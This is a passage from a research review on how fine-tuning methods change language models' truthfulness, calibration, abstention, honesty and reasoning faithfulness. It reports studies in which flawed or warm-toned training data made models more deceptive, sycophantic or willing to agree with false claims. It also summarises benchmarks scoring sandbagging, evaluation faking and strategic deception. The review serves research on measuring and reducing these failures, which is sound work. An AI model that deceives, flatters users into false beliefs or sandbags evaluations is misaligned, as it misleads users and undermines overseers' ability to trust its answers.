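The second half could have a drawback that they didn't measure. They recommend setting λ to 100. With β at 0.1, a gap of 20 then gives a modelled preference of 0.03% instead of 88%, and reaching 88% takes a gap of 120. F-DPO may therefore push probabilities much further from the original model than standard DPO does. It could make a model both more truthful and more overconfident, and none of these tests would detect the overconfidence.

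### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning needn't reward only right answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q after each answer, and subtract the squared error from the usual reward:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. A model that states 70% gets 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, the highest average possible for that answer.

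When a model's stated confidence equals its true chance p of being correct, this reward averages p², so the model always earns more from an answer that is more likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, even though that confidence is perfectly accurate.

This doesn't work with every calibration penalty. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the incentive to answer correctly remains when the penalty has a suitable upper limit, as the squared error does.

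The researchers trained the base Qwen2.5-7B model with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
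|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the ordinary reward improved calibration on the trained task, HotpotQA, but worsened it elsewhere. A user who tested only HotpotQA would have seen ECE fall and missed the harm. The model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR improved both measures on every group of questions, but accuracy on the trained task was 0.9 points lower.

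RLCR's reward accounts for most of the improvement. When the model trained on the ordinary reward was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its HotpotQA ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

A second experiment, on 15,000 maths problems, had similar results. On other subjects, ECE was 0.45 before training, 0.49 with the ordinary reward and 0.25 with RLCR. SFT on 500 examples before RLCR lowered ECE to 0.18, but it also cut accuracy on those subjects to 43.8%, below the 47.8% before training, possibly because of forgetting.

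The RLCR model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 0.21. It also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. All these results come from one seven-billion-parameter model, and full GRPO training is more demanding than the typical hobbyist's LoRA run.

Later methods extend the idea. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes each user accepts an answer only above some confidence threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives 2qc − q², where q is the model's stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This equals RLCR's reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, and *CALIBER* (2026) covers confidence stated both before and after the reasoning.

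*ConfTuner* (2025) may be more practical for individual users because it uses the squared error as an ordinary fine-tuning loss. The model assigns probabilities to a set of confidence tokens, and the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the token closest to the model's true chance of being right.

### Why reinforcement learning suppresses "I don't know"

Rewarding only right answers teaches a model to guess, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. This happened in Kang and colleagues' experiments. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* tested four open-weight models after PPO training on about 40,000 competition maths problems. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models declined to answer between 0% and 16% of the time, although every training prompt had told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The paper reports that training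 could cut this refusal rate by more than 80%.

Mixing 10% unanswerable problems into the training data, which sharply raised abstention in Qwen2.5-7B, also raised it in that model's chat version and in Llama 3.1 8B, which went from declining almost none of these problems to declining 70–79%. The exception was a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, which still declined only 1% and 4% of the unanswerable problems on the two maths sets. Accuracy fell most on a set of difficult competition problems, where the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points.

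Another option is to give "I don't know" a small reward on every question. If that reward is 0.3, and a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the model scores best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

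A model that declines to answer can also give a more useful response than "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, with SFT and then GRPO, to decline unanswerable questions and either name the missing information or ask for it.

### The methods compared

An empty cell means that none of the studies described so far measured that effect.

| Method | Truthfulness | Calibration | Abstention | Strength of evidence |
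|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Often falls on unrelated questions | Best of three methods when the data covers the test tasks; worse after many passes through little data | Falls unless the examples include it | Moderate: several studies and models |
| DPO, general preferences | Hallucination rose in five of seven models | Poor in three selected models; mixed on task data | | Moderate for truthfulness, weak for calibration |
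| DPO, "I don't know" examples | | | Rises, but the model also declines good questions | Weak: one study |
| F-DPO | Better than standard DPO; smaller and less consistent gains on everyday requests | | | Weak to moderate: one study, seven models |
| ORPO, "I don't know" examples | | | Rises, but the model also declines good questions | Weak: one study |
| KTO | | | | |
| GRPO or PPO, rewards for right answers only | Little change in accuracy outside the trained task | Often better on the trained task; worse on others | Falls to almost nothing | Moderate: several studies, mostly small models |
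| GRPO with RLCR | Similar accuracy to ordinary rewards | Much better, though still poor on unfamiliar questions | | Weak to moderate: one model, two training sets |
| PPO with unanswerable questions | Small losses in maths accuracy, larger on hard problems | | Rises sharply in three of four models | Weak to moderate: one study |

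## Can flawed answers or a friendlier tone in the training data make a model less honest?

Wrong answers in the training data can make a model less honest on subjects the data doesn't cover, though the size of the effect varies widely between models and tests. Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. But training on chat data of any tone seems to cause some of that damage.

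### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write computer code with security holes. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by expressing disturbing views or recommending illegal acts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Others soon produced it by fine-tuning models on mistaken medical advice, flawed financial guidance and incorrect maths.

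One explanation is that the model learns to act like a source that gives bad answers, which may be easier than memorising thousands of separate mistakes. Some later work links the effect to internal features that represent personas. True but unfamiliar facts do damage through a different process.

Few hobbyists would deliberately train on bad advice, but many build their datasets from forum posts or another model's unchecked output, and some of those answers will be wrong.

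### Two tests of whether a model says what it believes

A false statement may come from ignorance, so a test of honesty has to establish what the model believes. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, does this by asking about the same fact twice. The first question is neutral, and the reply counts as the model's belief. The second gives the model a reason to lie. The model is dishonest if

answer under pressure ≠ belief

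*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that believes a product contains harmful substances but tells customers it is healthy. A model that said the same thing because it wrongly believed the product was safe would pass MASK, which measures honesty and not truthfulness.

They used three parts of MASK ("provided facts", "disinformation" and "statistics") and scored each by the percentage of honest answers. The percentages are consistent with sets of 274, 125 and 96 questions. With so few questions, two equally honest models could differ by chance by about 8 percentage points on the first set and 14 on the last.

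DeceptionBench, by Ji and colleagues, also looks at the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It counts a reply as deceptive if

reasoning = belief, but final answer ≠ belief

For example, a model may identify an advertising plan as unethical in its reasoning but go along with it in its final answer. The benchmark has 180 items in five categories: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), evaluation faking, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), strategic deception and honesty evasion. In both tests, another language model marks the responses.

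### Training on flawed code, maths and medical advice

Hu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with rank-32 LoRA for a single pass, much as a hobbyist might. Their datasets contained about 5,000 examples of code, 10,000 of maths and 7,000 of medical advice. Each set came in three versions, with correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers.

The model scored 56.9% on "provided facts" after training on correct maths and 34.3% after training on severely wrong maths. The difference is 62 answers out of 274, far too many to be chance. For medical advice, the score fell from 55.1% to 38.0%. The untuned model scored 47.8%, so part of each gap exists because correct data made the model more honest on this test. The model trained on severely wrong maths scored 13.5 points below the untuned model.

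Training on wrong financial or legal advice did more harm than training on wrong maths. Llama scored 49.3% on "provided facts" after training on correct financial answers, 21.2% after training on subtly wrong ones, and 15.0% after training on severely wrong ones. The corresponding scores for legal answers were 52.6%, 20.1% and 11.7%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B also scored much lower after training on wrong answers in either subject.

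The "disinformation" results are much less consistent. Training on flawed code lowered Llama's score from 71.2% to 36.8%, but training on flawed maths raised it. Qwen3-32B scored 75.2% after training on correct medical advice and 100% after training on severely wrong advice, which is hard to accept as a gain in honesty. Perhaps the training also changed the model's replies to the neutral questions, so that it gave the same false answer with and without pressure. MASK can't distinguish such a model from one that resists pressure.

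On DeceptionBench, a higher figure is worse. The table gives the percentage of deceptive replies over all five categories.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / subtly wrong / severely wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / subtly wrong / severely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7 / 31.6 / 26.8 | 20.0 / 25.6 / 27.8 |
| Maths | 24.0 / 24.3 / 31.1 | 21.7 / 22.2 / 20.0 |
| Medical advice | 22.2 / 29.4 / 34.5 | 17.8 / 15.6 / 22.8 |
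| No fine-tuning | 26.9 | 21.1 |

The clearest result is for Llama and medical advice, where deception rose from 22.16% to 34.46%. The paper calls this an increase of nearly 35%, but it is 12.3 percentage points, or 55% of the starting figure. After the researchers excluded a few replies, these rates correspond to 39 deceptive replies out of 176 and 61 out of 177. This gap would be unusual if the two models were equally deceptive. But the severely flawed model differs from the untuned one by only 7.5 points, which could be chance. In four of the six rows of three, severe errors did more harm than subtle ones, and in the Qwen maths row they did less harm than correct data.

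Rates for single categories are unreliable. Evaluation faking has only sixteen items, so one reply moves its rate by 6.25 percentage points. The paper also reports results for the untuned Qwen model in two tables. The overall deception rate was 21.7% in one and 21.1% in the other, but the rate for honesty evasion was 25.6% in one and 16.3% in the other. A category's rate can therefore change by 9 points without any training.

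### One wrong answer in a hundred

A user's dataset is more likely to contain a few bad answers than to consist entirely of them, so Hu, Wang and colleagues added different amounts of wrong medical advice to 10,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction set. They report that 1% bad data, about a hundred examples, lowered honesty on "provided facts" by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama, relative to the untuned models.

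The detailed results for Llama don't support the second figure. Dashes mark mixtures without a reported result.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Provided facts (% honest) | Disinformation (% honest) | Statistics (% honest) | DeceptionBench (% deceptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 | 26.9 |
| Alpaca only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 | 25.7 |
| With 1% bad advice | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 | – |
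| With 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | – |
| With 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 | 21.1 |
| With 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| With 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| With 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 | 30.6 |
| With 50% | – | – | – | 26.7 |

With 1% bad advice, Llama scored slightly higher than the untuned model on "provided facts", at 50.4% against 47.8%. The 8% fall reported in the text matches the run with 5% bad advice. Even so, a hundred bad examples seem to have done harm. The right comparison is with the model trained on Alpaca alone, and Llama scored 12.4 points lower than that model on "provided facts" and 13.6 points lower on "disinformation".

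DeceptionBench shows no such pattern. Llama's deception rate was lowest with 5% bad advice, peaked at 30% and fell again at 50%. Qwen's rose more steadily, from 18.9% with clean data to 22.8% with 2% bad advice and 26.3% with 20%. The paper presents the increase at 2% as clear misalignment, but it is a difference of seven replies.

In the "statistics" column, training on Alpaca alone, with no bad advice, cut honesty from 70.8% to 29.2%. Correct code, maths and medical data also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty, from 50.0% to between 9% and 15%. The paper hardly discusses these drops. Adding flawed data usually lowered the scores further. One possible cause is that the untuned models often evaded these questions, which is not lying, and that fine-tuning on data in which every question gets an answer stopped them from evading. Clean data did not raise Llama's overall deception rate, so a user who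 ran only DeceptionBench would have missed the change.

Ordinary ability tests would have missed the harm from bad advice as well. Llama trained with 5% bad advice scored 70.2% on MMLU and 77.4% on GSM8K, compared with 69.8% and 77.4% without it.

#### Learning from users who want agreement

Flawed answers can also enter the data through user ratings. Hu, Wang and colleagues had Llama play a therapist to simulated users. Some were "biased" users who brought harmful ideas and gave higher ratings to replies that supported those ideas. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its 10,000 best-rated conversations.

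With SFT, the deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% at 20%, 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% at 100%. The paper stresses the effect of the first 10%, but that increase amounts to about four replies, and the rate fell again at 20%. Only the increase at the high end of the range is convincing. With KTO, which also learned from the worst-rated conversations, the rate rose less, to 32.2% when every user was biased. The result may still matter to a hobbyist who trains on thumbs-up ratings from a handful of friends, since a few people with the same bias could make up most of the sample.

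### A repeat on larger models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on four larger open-weight models from ByteDance, Tencent, Google and Alibaba, with 27 to 235 billion parameters. Flawed training data raised dishonesty on MASK and deception on DeceptionBench in all four. Subtle errors often did as much harm as severe ones, and sometimes more in ByteDance's model. People checking the data by eye are also more likely to miss subtle errors.

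The second study is not an independent replication of the first. Both come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, they share three authors, and the second uses the first one's training data and tests. It does show that the effect also occurs in larger models.

Liu and colleagues also mixed wrong medical advice into clean Alpaca data. With 1% bad advice, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was still about 30 points more dishonest on "provided facts" than before tuning, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B was 24 points more dishonest. They conclude that cleaning the data is not enough, but they don't discuss the result of their run with no bad advice. If clean Alpaca data alone made these models less honest, as it did Llama on "statistics", then the bad advice caused only part of the increase. Removing the last 1% might solve the problem if clean data made them more honest. Cutting the bad advice from 50% to 1% did reduce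 the harm in every model.

### Training a model to sound warm

Tone is a more common reason to fine-tune than medical advice, and changing it looks harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether it is. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. They told it to keep the meaning and the facts, and a check of 50 rewritten messages found that it had.

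They trained four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-32B) using LoRA at rank 8 and a low learning rate of 1e-5. They also trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. To measure warmth, they used a small older model to calculate whether a reply was more likely to follow "The friend said" or "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply in the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models at that point, after only about 200 weight updates with batches of 16.

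The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation part of MASK and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap widened when the researchers added personal remarks to the questions. When the user mentioned being sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 when the user also made an emotional remark. In the paper's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

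#### Is warmth to blame, or fine-tuning?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and maths, apart from an 8.6-point fall in the smallest model's MMLU score. They refused harmful requests about as often, so the problem wasn't a general loss of safety training. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

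The most important control was a "cold" fine-tune, which used the same conversations rewritten to be direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested cold fine-tuning on two models, and the Nature version added GPT-4o. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions.

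This shows that warm and cold data have different effects, but not what effect the same conversations would have had without rewriting. A direct style might improve accuracy by itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared a version of the data that kept the original replies with one that used warm replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source, nearly ten times as many.

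They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from training questions that resembled their tests. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, the tone suited the task: direct for maths and law, firm when the user wanted agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. The table gives scores as percentages, and higher is better on both tests. The MASK scores cover only the disinformation part of that test.

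| Model and test | Untuned | Original chats | Warm chats | Task data, all warm | Task data, matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MASK | 50 | 34 | 42 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B, MASK | 31 | 63 | 65 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, MASK | 68 | 42 | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | 74 | 71 |
| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | 73 | 73 |

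With the chat data, warmth didn't lower scores on these two tests, since the models trained on the original replies scored as low as the warm ones or lower. A user who trains on thousands of old ChatGPT conversations can therefore expect a less truthful model, whatever the tone of the replies. Training on questions closer to the tests almost eliminated the loss on TruthfulQA.

On the honesty test, MASK, however, all three warm models trained on the task data scored lower than the untuned models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. They also scored lower than the models with matched tone, by 15, 29 and 7 points, although the questions in the two training sets were identical. The 7-point gap is about nine answers and could be chance, but the other two are harder to explain that way. So in this experiment, the title's defence of empathy holds for truthfulness but not for honesty. The experiment had no version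 of the task data in a neutral tone, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from warmth alone.

The two studies also tested different situations. Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects when a user was sad or suggested a wrong answer. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, and these affected their warm models about as much as the untuned ones. On TriviaQA, for example, accuracy fell by 5 points in the warm Llama model and 4 in the untuned one. Because they did not combine these remarks with wrong suggestions on factual questions, their results do not contradict Ibrahim and colleagues' finding about users who are both upset and mistaken.

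#### Trying a prompt first

A user who wants a friendlier model may not need to fine-tune one. Ibrahim and colleagues found that putting their warmth instructions in the system prompt raised error rates less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did, but still by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

The wording of the prompt matters a lot. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues gave untuned Llama 3.1 8B the same warmth instructions, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58%. A prompt that asked for warmth but put accuracy first raised the score to 80%, and raised honesty on MASK from 50% to 85%. No fine-tuned version of that model did as well on either test. The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy much less. On opinion questions, the model still chose the user's stated view 77% of the time, down from 96%.

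### Agreement in preference data and personas

Preference tuning might reward flattery directly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three collections of human judgements. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim calls for correction or doubt, but their main measure for these collections covered all agreement, whether or not the user was right.

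Raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of it came from cases where the user was right. The datasets differed most on false claims about morals or relationships. On these, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Anyone using DPO could therefore reduce the risk by choosing the dataset carefully, or by removing pairs in which the preferred answer endorses a false claim.

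Automated judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a language model to score its answers. Scoring rules that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played down the same values. The effect was small, and the researchers had deliberately picked twenty values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Putting a user's profile in the prompt just before the question had a larger effect without any training, adding an average of 7 points across 14 models.

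Role-play models may also be less honest, because many of them play characters who are meant to be agreeable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) used prompts to give 13 open-weight models agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeable personas made some models considerably more sycophantic, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two popular choices for fine-tuning. Others, such as Granite 3.3 2B, changed much less, and some models were less sycophantic with a persona than with a generic prompt. Models trained to stay in character, rather than prompted to, might behave differently. Community models tuned to refuse less also need their own tests of truthfulness.

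### Countering a trait during training

If a dataset teaches sycophancy along with something useful, a user might try to block the unwanted part. Chen and colleagues introduced a way to do this with *persona vectors*. Such a vector is the direction in which a model's internal activity moves when it shows a trait. Adding the vector to the activity h at one layer strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait:

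h′ = h + c v

Here v is the persona vector and c sets the strength. *Preventative steering* adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training examples call for a shift of 4 units towards sycophancy. If the added vector supplies 3, the weights have to learn only 1, so a shift of 1 unit remains when the user removes the vector.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of three chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on data full of sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, a judge model's score for the trait rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained with the strongest steering they tried.

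| Model | Sycophancy score (%) | Hallucination score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 |

Steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination but did not prevent either. Llama's sycophancy fell most, while its hallucination barely changed. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than a few points.

The main side effect was on refusals. Steering against hallucination made all three models much more likely to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of such requests that succeeded fell from 72% to 4%. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering largely restored refusals that the hallucination data had weakened. Steering against sycophancy had small effects that differed between tests, though on one test the larger Qwen model complied with 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Each result comes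 from a single run. None of the tests measured calibration or honesty under pressure, so a lower sycophancy score here doesn't establish that the model became more honest.

A user can also steer a model while it answers, without changing its weights. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge", which other researchers had extracted without sycophancy in mind. In Gemma 2 27B, the skeptic vector lowered the rate of agreement with users' opinions by 9.6 percentage points from 59.7%, slightly more than a vector built to reduce sycophancy. In Qwen3 32B, the skeptic and judge vectors also reduced the model's preference for agreeing, and it still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly. But random vectors of the same strength reduced that preference too, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model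 in any direction. When the steering was too strong, the model's output broke down, and one vector left it repeating the same phrase.

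## Do a fine-tuned model's explanations and summaries stay faithful?

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers depend less on its written reasoning, especially when a small model trains on answers that contain no reasoning. Whether a model stays faithful to a document in its prompt depends mostly on the training data, and some fine-tuning makes it more faithful. A fine-tuned model can often name a strong trait it has picked up when asked about that trait directly, but it rarely mentions one in reply to an open question. There is little evidence on small, user-made fine-tunes, especially on their summaries and their accounts of their own work.

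### Does the written reasoning still drive the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if the answer depends on it. A model might instead reach an answer early and then write a plausible argument for it. To tell the two apart, researchers change something and check whether the answer changes. In the table's example, a boy has 5 cards and his brother has 3 fewer, so the brother has 2 and together they have 7.

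| Test | What the researcher does | Sign of faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stops the reasoning partway and asks for the answer | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replaces the remaining steps with "(...)" | The answer changes |
| Inserted error | Changes the brother's 2 cards to 4 | The answer becomes 9 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the steps but keeps their meaning | The answer stays at 7 |
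| Hint | Adds "I think it's 8" to the question | If the answer becomes 8, the reasoning mentions the hint |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

Each test can mislead. A model will seem unfaithful if it corrects the inserted error, or if the sum is easy enough for it to do without any steps. DeceptionBench instead checks whether a model's answer contradicts its reasoning.

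*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a hobbyist's. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. Each run made two passes through one dataset, either medical exam questions (MedQA), common-sense questions about short passages (CosmosQA) or maths problems (GSM8K). Only the GSM8K answers included reasoning steps. They tested the models on all three datasets and on MedMCQA.

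After training on CosmosQA or MedQA, the model more often gave the same answer when its reasoning was cut short or replaced by filler. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which should make no difference, changed its answers more often on average. Faithfulness declined with adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the researchers tuned through OpenAI's service, changed little. The researchers chart the changes but don't give a figure for the average loss.

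In one medical example, the tuned Llama model's reasoning decayed into repeating, step after step, that the patient's eye pain and blurry vision were serious and needed immediate attention. But the untuned model's reasoning on the same question wasn't faithful either. It described an ulcer in a photograph that a text-only model couldn't have seen, argued for herpes simplex, and then chose herpes zoster.

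The model trained on GSM8K kept more of its faithfulness. That may be because its training answers included reasoning or because they were about maths, and the experiment can't separate the two. A user who wants to keep a model's reasoning useful has some reason to include worked steps in the training answers.

#### Lost faithfulness or lost ability?

Llama's accuracy with written reasoning also fell in many of these tests, which complicates the result because a model that can't carry out the steps properly can't carry an error through them either. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) measured how closely these two abilities go together. The models tracked four letters as they swapped places between four boxes, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the rest of the reasoning and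 the answer followed from it. The table shows some of the results for models as downloaded, in percent.

| Model | Steps correct before the edit | Answer follows the edit | Follows the edit, where the model's own steps had been correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 73 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 85 | 88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96 | 91 | 91 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

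Across 25 models, the correlation between the first two columns was 0.99. Ability isn't the only factor, because small models followed the edit less often even on problems where their own steps had been correct. Still, a fine-tune that damages a small model's reasoning would probably lower its score on this test too. Compression to 4 bits alone reduced the share of Qwen3 4B's answers that followed the edit from 91% to 87%, so a fair comparison needs the same compression before and after tuning.

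Xin also found almost no difference between Qwen3 models of four billion parameters or more before and after their maker's chat training. That is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on a user's few hundred examples, and no one seems to have repeated Lobo and colleagues' experiment on newer open models.

The hint test has the same gap. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) applies it to open-weight reasoning models. By Xin's account, a model's family and training method were better predictors than its size of whether it admitted to using a hint. Training evidently matters, but these models were trained by developers, not fine-tuned by users.

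#### Training for faithful reasoning

Fine-tuning can also target faithfulness. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question. They scored each chain on one of the tests above, then trained LoRA adapters on either the best chain alone (SFT) or the best and worst as a pair (DPO).

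Most of the scores measure how far the probability of the original answer falls after the change, and they were low before training. In untuned Llama 3.1 8B, cutting the reasoning short on OpenBookQA lowered that probability by only 12 percentage points. Training raised scores by an average of 1.3 points with SFT and 2.0 points with DPO. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points on OpenBookQA and hardly changed on a set of logic puzzles.

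Training that improved results on one test didn't always improve them on the others. Training models to respond to inserted errors made them less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because models do well on the first test by reacting to changes in the text and on the second by ignoring them. Adding two adapters together, one trained on the cutting-short test and one on filler, raised Llama's scores on both to 38 points, far above either adapter alone. Some of that gain may come from a larger total change to the weights, and the paraphrase score got slightly worse.

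An older paper, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), suggests a larger loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning made reasoning on TruthfulQA more faithful but cut accuracy by about 20%. *LIFT* (2025) and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also use LoRA to improve faithfulness.

### Does the model still follow a supplied document?

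When a user pastes a document into the prompt and asks for a summary or an answer based on it, a faithful model uses the text even if it conflicts with what the model learned in training. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that this ability often declines when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned to chat. In the paper's main test, the model has to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text.

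The ability seems to be masked rather than lost. Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92% of the hidden sentence's keywords in the usual chat format, in which special markers separate the user's text from the model's, and 96% without the markers. The markers also shifted the model's attention away from the user's text. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn this shift from training examples they could answer from memory, where reading the user's text doesn't help.

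That first comparison used developers' chat models, but the researchers also fine-tuned pre-trained Llama models themselves, using QLoRA on three public chat collections. They scored each training answer by how much attention a small model gave to the user's text while producing it. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM passed their threshold for depending on that text. In a second version of each run, they added a special token to those instructions, and later put the same token in the test prompts. The table compares the two versions, in percent. SQuAD consists of questions about a supplied passage.

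| Model and training data | Hidden sentence: ordinary / with token | SQuAD: ordinary / with token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ShareGPT | 33.8 / 70.1 | 76.8 / 79.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, UltraChat | 98.5 / 97.3 | 83.8 / 85.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, WizardLM | 73.8 / 92.5 | 82.9 / 83.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ShareGPT | 89.6 / 94.0 | 83.1 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraChat | 100 / 100 | 85.1 / 86.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 98.5 / 98.7 | 88.3 / 88.5 |

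The token helped most where ordinary training had produced the worst results. The choice of dataset mattered more, since Llama 2 scored 34% after training on ShareGPT and 98% after training on UltraChat, on texts of the same length. In the worst case, the token also lowered the model's rating for general chat from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. These datasets hold 57,000 to 208,000 conversations, far more than most hobbyists use. The table has no scores from before training, so we can't tell how much each run lowered the score.

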